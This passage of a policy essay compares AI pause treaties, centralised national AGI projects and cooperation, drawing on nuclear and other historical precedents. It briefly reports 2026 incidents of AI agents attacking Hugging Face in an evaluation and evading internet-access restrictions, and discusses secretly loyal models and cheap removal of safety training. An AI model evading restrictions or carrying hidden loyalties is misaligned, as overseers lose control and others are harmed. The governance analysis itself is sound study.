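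MIRI's team would answer that inspectors can look for the chips, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones. The export controls are also weak evidence about a treaty, because China opposed them and would have helped to write the treaty. But they do show that a large country outside an agreement can rebuild some of what others deny it.

Hidden projects are harder to rule out. Under the draft agreement, inspectors can visit a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council has to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and leaving each to run its own intelligence operation.

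If a country appears to be building superintelligence, members may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. They should normally try sanctions and diplomacy before sabotage, seizing chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures may deter cheating, but they also make it harder to leave legitimately. A state can usually withdraw from an ordinary treaty that it thinks has outlived its purpose, but a state that left this one and started a large training run might be bombed, because the measures also apply to countries outside the agreement.

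Even a false rumour of a secret project could end a pause. The paper accepts that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The longer a pause has to last, the more likely it is to fail this way. If the chance of collapse is 5 per cent a year, a pause has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. An 80 per cent chance would require a yearly risk of about 1 per cent.

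How much faster the race would be after a pause collapsed depends on what the pause had stopped. If it stopped large training runs but algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same computing power would achieve 243 times as much after five years. That figure is probably too high, because researchers would learn less about algorithms without large experiments to test them. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, but the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the same money would buy 4 times as much computing after five years and 256 times as much after twenty.

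A foreseeable jump could also help make a pause permanent. Barnett expects that governments would keep extending the pause if they saw the jump coming, and each extension would make the eventual jump larger. Governments could avoid this by raising the permitted scale of training in small steps, as long as enforcement still worked while the limit rose.

MIRI's team also considered having governments decommission existing chips along with the factories that make them. A cheating country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. But if the world decided that AI was safe after all, everyone would face the same delay. The team chose to keep the chips, mainly so that people could keep using existing AI, and accepted that a country could break out of the agreement more quickly.

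### Who would end the pause, and on what test?

*A Narrow Path*, the plan with a twenty-year halt, begins with emergency measures in individual countries. Governments then build a lasting international oversight system. Once it is in place, researchers work on the foundations of controllable AI, including a science of measuring intelligence and engineering methods that are safe by design.

If the halt expires after twenty years, nobody has to assemble a coalition to lift it, so vetoes are not a problem. But the date would be set without knowing how the research will go. If researchers solved alignment after eight years, the world would wait another twelve for little reason. If they had not solved it after twenty, governments would have to agree on an extension just as their companies were preparing to restart. The states running the oversight system would probably end up deciding when to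 lift the halt, using the plan's scientific aims as a rough test, and they could argue for years about whether a science of intelligence was mature enough.

MIRI's draft relies on conditions, with no end date. The authors suggest several that governments might set before lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
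- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The paper leaves the exact list open, and the council would decide when the world had met the conditions.

If lifting a pause required expert consensus, a few sceptics could have something close to a veto, because experts currently disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A record of successful alignment research is a better test, though an indirect one, because researchers can build that record with existing models.

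The draft has one safeguard against restrictions that quietly accumulate. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This power is meant for cases where inaction would be a security risk, so it would mostly be used to tighten the rules, and there is no equally quick way to loosen them.

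Much of this difficulty is deliberate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the belief that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and anyone who believes that will fear a lenient test much more than a slow one. MIRI concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But it prefers an agreement that can last for decades, because alignment may turn out to be very hard and because leaders could still end a long halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough. In effect, MIRI treats the long halt as the flexible choice, which is correct only if the council would really agree to end it.

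An older proposal leaves more to judgement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It discusses restricting the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that they can be developed and deployed safely. The length of the pause would depend heavily on which experts had to be confident and how confident they had to be, so two governments could accept the same wording and expect pauses of very different lengths.

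Conditional treaties would start a pause only when an agreed event occurred. In the version Amir describes, states would slow work on the most capable systems once those systems crossed a risk threshold, and would check on the few developers able to build them. He attributes a similar idea to Anthropic, which has argued for agreeing in advance on mechanisms to slow or halt development until safeguards catch up.

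A treaty that sets a clear trigger for starting a pause also needs a test for ending it. If a model's ability to help make a biological weapon sets off the pause, the model will still have that ability two years later, so the test would have to measure whether safeguards had improved, and somebody would have to apply it. One solution is to combine a trigger with a time limit, as in Buterin's reserve pause, which would last one or two years. Governments that wanted a longer halt would then have to argue for it, whereas under MIRI's draft, governments that wanted to resume would have to argue for resuming.

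The AI Futures Project's ten-year slowdown partly avoids the problem, because development never stops completely. Governments would not have to lift the restrictions on a single day, and each stage would produce evidence about the next. But the participants would have to keep agreeing on the right speed for all ten years.

### Earlier moratoriums

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Here are five well-known cases, including some of his.

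| Moratorium | Purpose | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974–75 | Give scientists time to assess the hazards of joining DNA from different organisms | When an international meeting had considered the risks | The Asilomar conference replaced it with safety rules in February 1975 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Let the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiate a test ban | One year at first, then extended during the talks | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later |
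| Commercial whaling, agreed 1982 | Let whale populations recover while scientists assessed them | A review by 1990 at the latest | Still in force, but Norway hunts under a formal objection and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Review experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | When the government had adopted a new policy | The government lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure |
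| US civil supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Protect people from sonic booms | None | A presidential order of June 2025 told the aviation regulator to repeal the ban |

The DNA pause lasted about seven months and the gain-of-function pause about three years, and both were ended deliberately. Each pause had a definite task to finish, and a small group could declare it finished. The molecular biologists had also imposed the DNA pause on themselves and wanted to return to work. Like today's AI researchers, they worried about their own inventions, but they could keep a dangerous organism inside a secure laboratory, and no rival state was racing them. The argument over gain-of-function research continued after its pause ended, and in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

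The moratorium on nuclear testing is politically the closest case to AI, because it involved rival powers that feared falling behind and could not fully check on each other. It collapsed in 1961, after the Soviet Union had prepared new tests in secret, and more nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year. Barnett counts it as a moratorium that became a lasting ban, because a 1963 treaty outlawed tests above ground. That treaty succeeded partly because it covered tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left both sides free to continue underground. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have more trouble finding a dangerous activity that rivals could easily detect and would be willing to give up.

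The whaling moratorium supports the fear that a pause will never end. Scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, and the International Whaling Commission accepted it in 1994, but its members never agreed on the inspection rules needed to use it. By then, many of them opposed whaling altogether. Ending the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, so its opponents can't lift it, even though its original purpose was to let stocks recover. Meanwhile, the countries that most wanted to hunt whales found ways to do so. A pause on AI might likewise bind only the states that cared least about resuming.

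The ban on supersonic flight over land was a badly chosen rule because it limited speed when the problem was noise. It therefore also applied to aircraft that might have flown fast without a loud boom. Companies had little reason to develop aircraft they could not legally fly over land, so the evidence for changing the rule was slow to arrive. A cap on training operations has a similar weakness, because the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

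These cases can show how moratoriums succeed or fail, but k can't be estimated by counting them. They aren't a random sample of moratoriums, and long disputes are easier to remember than pauses that ended quietly. None of the five held back a technology from which companies and governments expected to gain as much as they do from AI. That expectation adds to the pressure to end a pause, whether or not anyone has passed a safety test.

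### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Several AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

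Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pause covered only the activities that the company thought most likely to cause trouble.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It set no date for resuming but said it would do so once it was confident in additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself.

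Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outside body could have enforced the old promise, and competition gave the company a reason to abandon it.

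These events show how easily a developer can undo restraint that it has imposed on itself. They provide little evidence about an enforced pause, which would be harder to begin and which no single company could end. OpenAI needed no other company's or government's consent to restart its largest run. If MIRI's draft had been in force and the run had exceeded the draft's limit, a restart would have needed the agreement of both the US and Chinese governments.

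## How hard would a centralised lead be to give up?

Anthropic's refusal to pause without a significant lead reflects an argument that also appeals to governments, which is that only those well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. On this view, a centralised lead preserves the option to slow down. Critics reply that a government would find the lead hard to give up, and that getting ahead would change its rivals and its own institutions in ways that could outlast the lead.

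### The case for getting ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

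He also thinks safety depends on a lead. A project two years ahead can give up part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months at a dangerous point or moving much of its computing power to alignment research, while a project two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing. He considers a treaty unstable, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. By contrast, the arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more.

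Aschenbrenner would end the contest by offering China and other rivals a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs.

Martin and colleagues describe two situations in which a lead might be the only workable path. Rivals may be determined to race no matter what they are offered. Or the most dangerous capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that no defence could keep up once those capabilities spread, in which case a plan that only delays their spread would fail. If either is true, it matters much less that a lead is hard to reverse, since the more flexible path would not work. But Martin and colleagues also warn that by centralising too early, a government may start an arms race without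 getting the lead it wanted.

### How rivals respond

The size of a lead depends on the rival's speed as well as the leader's. Suppose the United States, with several competing companies, would take four years to reach superintelligence and China would take six. Merging the American companies cuts the American time to three years, but China merges its own companies in response and finishes in four. The United States finishes a year sooner than it would have, but its lead has fallen from two years to one.

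Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes this kind of response as quite likely. China might also try to slow the American project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. It would probably find a single project harder to steal from, but it would have more reason to try. The note also suggests that a government might not find it easy to use its lead as an opportunity to stop development. If it had justified the project by the need to beat China, it would struggle to explain to voters why it was stopping, even if it was further ahead than before.

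In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also fear that officials who think defeat is unacceptable will tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also expects rivals to do more than speed up. The leader could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Either prospect would give rivals good reason to sabotage the project, starting with covert operations to spoil training runs and going as far as attacks on data centres. Satellites could easily find a large government compound. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,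 and argues that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

It is hard to know whether a state would carry out such an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as potentially stabilising, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. A leader that protected its data centres well could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

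Aschenbrenner accepts that both sides will have strong incentives to strike first, and hopes his deal will prevent a last desperate attack. But he would have the leader offer it only when victory was clear, which may be too late, since a rival has most reason to attack just before the lead becomes decisive. By then, nobody could force the leader to keep its word. A promise not to interfere means little from a state that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, particularly since the next government of that state might not keep it.

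The leader could make its promise more credible by giving rivals something it couldn't take back, such as the weights of its best models. But then it would have no way to recover its lead if the rivals cheated. It could instead stop work and let them catch up, but they might not believe its promise because it could restart at any time. After years of export controls and cyber operations, they would probably suspect that the work had moved to a hidden site.

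*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps to bring about the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts. This is plausible because each government would see the other's preparations as proof of a race. But it is hard to tell how much of the race comes from national security arguments, because companies in both countries also have commercial reasons to build better AI.

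### Secrecy and control inside the project

In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge because he thinks private companies can't withstand Chinese espionage and no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He thinks a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers is more likely than outright nationalisation. Its researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in a secure facility and have less freedom to leave. These measures protect secrets from spies, but they also make it harder for a worried researcher to warn anyone outside.

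Outsiders would also know less about a single project. When several companies build advanced AI, each has experts who can recognise malpractice at the others and a commercial reason to expose it. Each also has to sell its best systems to keep up. Forethought notes that a government could order a single project to be open about its work and to sell access, but the project wouldn't need to do either to survive, so its leaders could more easily abandon these rules. Restoring competition would be much harder than merging the companies. A new company would need experienced staff, many chips and years of unpublished research, and the project would already have most of these.

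*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone inside a project could train its models to be secretly loyal to one person, and those models might pass the loyalty on to any successors they helped build. Or a few people could keep for themselves the only systems that can plan, hack and design weapons better than any human expert. Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties easier to hide and exclusive access easier to keep. No one has attempted a coup by these means, and the argument concerns systems more capable than any that Davidson and colleagues could study.

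Aschenbrenner considers private control the greater danger. He says that without government involvement, the head of an AI company might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for a very long time, but the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

That restraint depends partly on officers who can refuse orders, and perfectly obedient AI systems would remove it. Aschenbrenner warns of this danger under a dictator in his other essay, but it would be just as real under an elected leader. A centralised project could therefore begin under effective democratic control and lose it as the government adopted the AI systems it built.

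### Ways to keep a lead accountable

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also wants close allies to take part, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, partly as a check on American power. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent.

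Forethought would limit what the project does. It could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A leading developer could also have to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a competitor with the same chips would need about two years to close a tenfold gap on its own. The rule would therefore leave the leader well ahead but stop the gap from growing indefinitely.

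Forethought had not seen a plan strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. Its best guess, which it stressed was very uncertain, was that centralising would do more harm than good. That guess might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, or if AI takeover is a bigger danger than Forethought believed (it put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent). It also thought that the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses how to run one well, proposing seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

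Several governments could also own the project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an exploratory note, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview about this work, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discusses Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for a coalition led by the United States. The United States began with 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes, and an agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent. Intelsat is a case of a leading state giving up control of an important technology, but its satellites carried telephone calls and television, so the United States could lose a vote without fearing for its survival.

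### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Its experience shows that a project can outlive its original purpose, and that a state can lose its lead without reversing the steps it took to gain it.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German effort was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed, and work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945 to the first test in July.

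The United States still had reasons for having a bomb after Germany's defeat, because it was at war with Japan and officials had discussed Japanese targets since 1943. But the project had cost nearly $2 billion by then, and few people knew enough to question it. Even Harry Truman, the vice president, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. That July, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender, but it did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima.

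In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls later. Each side wanted the other to go first in taking a step that would be hard to reverse.

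A United Nations commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out. The American monopoly may not have caused this failure. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the country. Still, the United States did little to build trust, and it tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

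Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act the same summer. The Act ended wartime military control by moving nuclear work from the army to a civilian commission. But it also made nuclear materials and the plants that produced them government property, and it stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The Quebec Agreement did not protect Britain, partly because most members of Congress had never heard of it. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and a year later it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used a bomb. The Quebec Agreement, which is Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance, therefore failed as a check on American power within a few years.

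The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that spies had helped it copy from an American design. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953. Losing the monopoly gave the United States a reason to race harder, and in January 1950 Truman announced that it would work on a hydrogen bomb.

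| Part of the monopoly | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Being the only country with the bomb | Ended with the Soviet test of August 1949 |
| Army control of nuclear work | A civilian commission took over in January 1947 |
| Government ownership of reactors and nuclear fuel | A 1954 law let companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel |
| Ban on sharing secrets with allies | Congress loosened it in 1954, and in 1958 allowed close work with Britain on weapons |
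| Secrecy about weapon design | Still in force |
| The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack | Still in force |
| The nuclear arsenal | Grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and still numbered about 3,700 in 2023 |

The United States loosened its control over reactors and fuel fairly soon, because it could do so by changing its own laws, and companies and allies wanted it to. Reducing its nuclear arsenal was much harder, because by then the Soviet Union had one too. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of American and Soviet nuclear missiles was signed only in 1987, 38 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended.

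This history also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's arguments. He says the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to establish rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and wants it to do the same with AI. But the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed while it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union also had a large arsenal and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two superpowers wrote much of the treaty together.

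Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the American nuclear lead was never decisive. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and could not have stopped the Soviet programme without a major war. A lead in superintelligence might be far more powerful. Rivals would then be less able to refuse a deal, but the leading country's own citizens would also be less able to make it offer one.

### How long do AI leads last?

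So far, no AI developer has stayed ahead for long. The research institute Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capability index from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that the best models with open weights were four months behind the best closed ones, so almost anyone with enough chips can soon run something close to a leading model.

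These leads are much shorter than the one Aschenbrenner wants. He thinks a two-year lead would be healthy and a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The four-month gap to open models is closer to two months, as is MIRI's estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A government that centralised today would first have to build most of the lead it hoped to use for safety.

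The evidence applies only imperfectly to a government project. Epoch counts changes of leader between companies, many of them in the same country, so one country can stay ahead while the leading company changes. The count also covers only released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released. A centralised project would probably be more secretive. It could forbid its members to publish weights, and outsiders could no longer train their own models on the best models' answers, so the gap between the best models and open ones might well grow.

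AI that does AI research could change the pattern more fundamentally. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that does such research 100 times as fast as a person and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. Suppose one country starts this process six months before its rival. By the time the rival starts, the leader has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. If the rival moves at the same speed, it stays six months behind, but a six-month gap now means a much larger difference in ability. The leader might use that difference to disable the rival's project or to make itself safe from attack, and then it would no longer matter how quickly the rival could have caught up.

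Progress might also slow again before this happened. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and the experiments need chips, which AI researchers can't produce just by thinking faster. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that competitors may soon catch up with the first project to build AGI, or that a large enough acceleration may turn that project into something like a world government. A rival could also steal the leader's weights and use them to begin its own automated research. The turnover that Epoch recorded can't settle whether rivals would catch up, because it happened while people still directed the research.

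A centralised lead could therefore be hard to reverse even though leads in AI have been short. If leads stay short, the leading state will probably lose its advantage within months, perhaps before it has gained any time for safety work. Its rivals will still have the projects they started in response, and its own government may still have the surveillance powers and secrecy laws it adopted to protect the lead. China, for example, would have little reason to break up a merged national AI project simply because it had overtaken the American one.

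## Does cooperation keep the other paths open?

Cooperation between AI developers leaves most existing arrangements in place. Companies stay separate, so a government can still merge them later. Rival officials keep talking, and a few years of kept promises give each side some reason to believe a larger promise from the other.

Cooperation may also produce information that the other paths need. Inspectors who check compliance with shared safety rules learn where the advanced chips are, and a pause would require the same information. A government that supervises several companies learns which of them could run a national project. Martin and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning when they call cooperation the most flexible path.

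But no government can have all of these advantages at once. A shared register of chips makes a pause easier and a secret sprint for the lead harder, while a hidden reserve of chips has the opposite effects. Rivals may also notice preparations for a sprint and start their own, so keeping that option ready can damage cooperation even if nobody uses it.

### Six possible moves

| Move | What it requires | What blocks it | Does it get harder with time? |
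|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation to pause | Consent of the main AI states, a count of advanced chips, an agreed reason to stop | Expected profits, fear of secret projects, weights already published | Enforcement does, as training gets cheaper. Practice at inspection and clearer evidence of danger would help |
| Cooperation to centralised lead | One government willing to merge its companies, and a real margin over rivals | Company owners, foreign partners, rivals who are nearly level | The merger need not. The margin gets harder to build if shared rules help rivals catch up |
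| Centralised lead to cooperation | Rivals who believe the leader's offer, and new or revived competitors at home | Secrecy, lost trust, rival projects already under way | Yes, in most cases |
| Centralised lead to pause | A leader willing to stop while ahead, and inspection of secret sites | The same distrust, and voters who have heard for years that the rival must not win | Yes, unless the leader grows strong enough to impose a halt on everyone |
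| Pause to cooperation | Consent of every state with a veto, and a safety test that developers can pass | Disagreement about the test, fear of a sudden jump in ability | Yes, if hardware keeps improving. Successful safety research would make it easier |
| Pause to centralised lead | A state that leaves or cheats, with enough chips and staff to restart first | Inspectors, sanctions, sabotage | Cheaper computing makes it easier, but skilled staff drift away |

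One government can abandon cooperation and start a race by itself, but moving from cooperation to a pause requires the consent of all the leading states. A government that cooperates to keep a pause available is therefore relying on every partner not to start a race first.

A failed attempt at a pause can also damage cooperation. Martin and colleagues warn that a pause that slows only the most careful developers may be worse than no attempt, because those developers lose the time they would have spent on defences.

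Martin and colleagues think moving from a pause to a centralised lead is infeasible, yet much of MIRI's draft treaty is designed to prevent that move. The move may be infeasible for a government that keeps its promises but still be the main danger from a government that breaks them.

### When limits on computing power stop working

The options that cooperation leaves open expire, as financial options do, but nobody knows when. They can expire even while every partner follows the rules.

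Progress in AI is the most general cause of the other paths closing. While states cooperate, their developers keep building stronger systems. If one of those systems can do most AI research by itself, the time between a clear warning and a disaster may become shorter than the time governments need to negotiate.

A pause that relies on limiting computing power has a more measurable deadline, because it can work only while dangerous training needs more computing power than a hidden project could get. Suppose such training needs 100 times as much today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every h months. The gap then closes after h × log₂(100) months, or about 6.6h months.

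Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the hundredfold gap would last 4.4 years, or between 2.8 and 7.8 years across the full range. The hundredfold gap is hypothetical. Their study also measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

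Governments need part of that time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union presented their first drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August and September 1965. States began signing it in July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970, about four and a half years after the first drafts. At that speed, a treaty limiting AI training would take effect at about the time a 4.4-year gap closed. "Cooperate now and pause later if necessary" can therefore work only if negotiators prepare the pause while cooperation is still going well.

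More recent evidence suggests that small projects may gain less than large ones from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on small models with published estimates for other improvements, but could explain less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest depended on scale. It came mainly from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which helps large training runs much more than small ones. A hidden project is likely to be small, so limits on computing might work for longer than the eight-month figure implies.

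However, a hidden project could adapt someone else's published model instead of training one from scratch, or run that model for longer on each problem. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that a model can give better answers when it has more computing time, and a cap on training does not limit that time.

In late 2026, Chinese companies still had not found algorithms good enough to make chips unimportant. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that new American restrictions in November had slowed the development of some Chinese models, though this evidence is second-hand and covers only a few weeks.

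Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training also helps the largest developers, which will usually discover a new ability before others can afford it. These developers could use their head start to warn governments and prepare defences, as they are meant to under cooperative development. The head start is useful for defence only if the defences can be built and installed before the ability spreads.

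### Weights that nobody can recall

A government can tighten a limit on computing power after making a mistake, but it can't take back a model's published weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

Published weights also let users remove the developer's safeguards. Gade and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, undid the safety training of a later Meta model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Once a company has published the weights, it can't repair a weakness for everyone at once, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It can only offer a better version and hope that people choose it.

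Better safeguards may reduce this problem. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Teaching the resulting models the missing knowledge took far more effort than undoing ordinary safety training, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

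How much a model's release undermines a later pause depends on how capable the model is. If it is well below the dangerous level, a pause on stronger systems can still work, and the released copies will gradually become less useful against newer defences. If it is above that level, a pause has nothing left to prevent, at least for that ability. Cooperating developers could therefore keep the option of a pause open by agreeing on which abilities rule out publication, but a single developer outside the agreement could remove that option for everyone by releasing such a model.

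Open weights protect a different option. When many companies can study and adapt good models, one government finds it harder to keep AI to itself, and competitors can recover more easily if a centralised project ends. Someone who fears permanent concentration of power may therefore favour publishing a model's weights, even at the loss of some control over misuse. A supporter of a pause would advise against publishing the same model, and could also say this keeps options open.

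### Dependence and drift

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators. Early on, they can change a technology easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they do, companies and users depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

For AI, the dilemma depends on what a pause would stop. If it only stopped the training of stronger models, a hospital could keep using its current model to read scans, so ordinary users have less reason to resist such a halt than a recall of existing systems. Investors have more reason than users to resist it, because they have paid for data centres expecting later models to earn more. An army that expects its rival's next system to be better would also resist.

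Cooperation inside one country can also turn into a race between countries without anyone deciding to start one. Suppose a government asks its three leading companies to share safety tests and protect their models from theft. It then asks them to keep the results from foreigners, gives them priority for chips and starts using their models in its army. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but a rival government would see a national project forming. Martin and colleagues think this drift is especially likely if the leading companies are all in one country and the government ends up controlling what they build. To prevent this, international cooperation would have to begin early enough to give the rival another explanation for these steps.

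### Flexibility against credibility

If states can leave an agreement at any time, each keeps the freedom to change course, but none can rely on the others' restraint. Making it harder to leave gives each state more assurance about the others but takes away some of that freedom.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want less freedom. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but cannot make the promise believable. If he has a shameful secret, he can make himself safer by confessing it to the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the victim talked.

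States that limit AI are in a similar position. A leading state that wants others to stop might let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or place some of its chips where it can't use them without its partners' consent. These steps make its own promise to stop more believable because they are hard to undo.

Schelling also noted that people who don't trust each other can divide one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side risks much on any single step. In an AI agreement, each state might first declare its largest computing sites, then allow visits, and only later accept a limit on training. But a slow sequence uses up the years in which limits on computing power can work.

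Many treaties let states leave, but few states do. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the international law scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. That is fewer than three withdrawals for every ten agreements, even though many of the agreements had dozens of members. Helfer argues that a right to leave works like insurance. It can persuade cautious states to join, or to accept stricter rules than they would if they could not leave, and a member that threatens to leave may win changes to the agreement. But if leaving is too easy, other members have less reason to invest in it.

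His count is encouraging about treaties in general but is weak evidence about an AI treaty, because leaving most multilateral agreements could not give any state a decisive military advantage. There have been some important departures from arms control treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time after six months' notice.

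North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little protection a notice period may give. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Other governments then had almost four years to respond before North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and they still failed to stop it. A state that left an AI agreement with its chips and staff intact might need only months to build something dangerous.

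### What a fixed term would do

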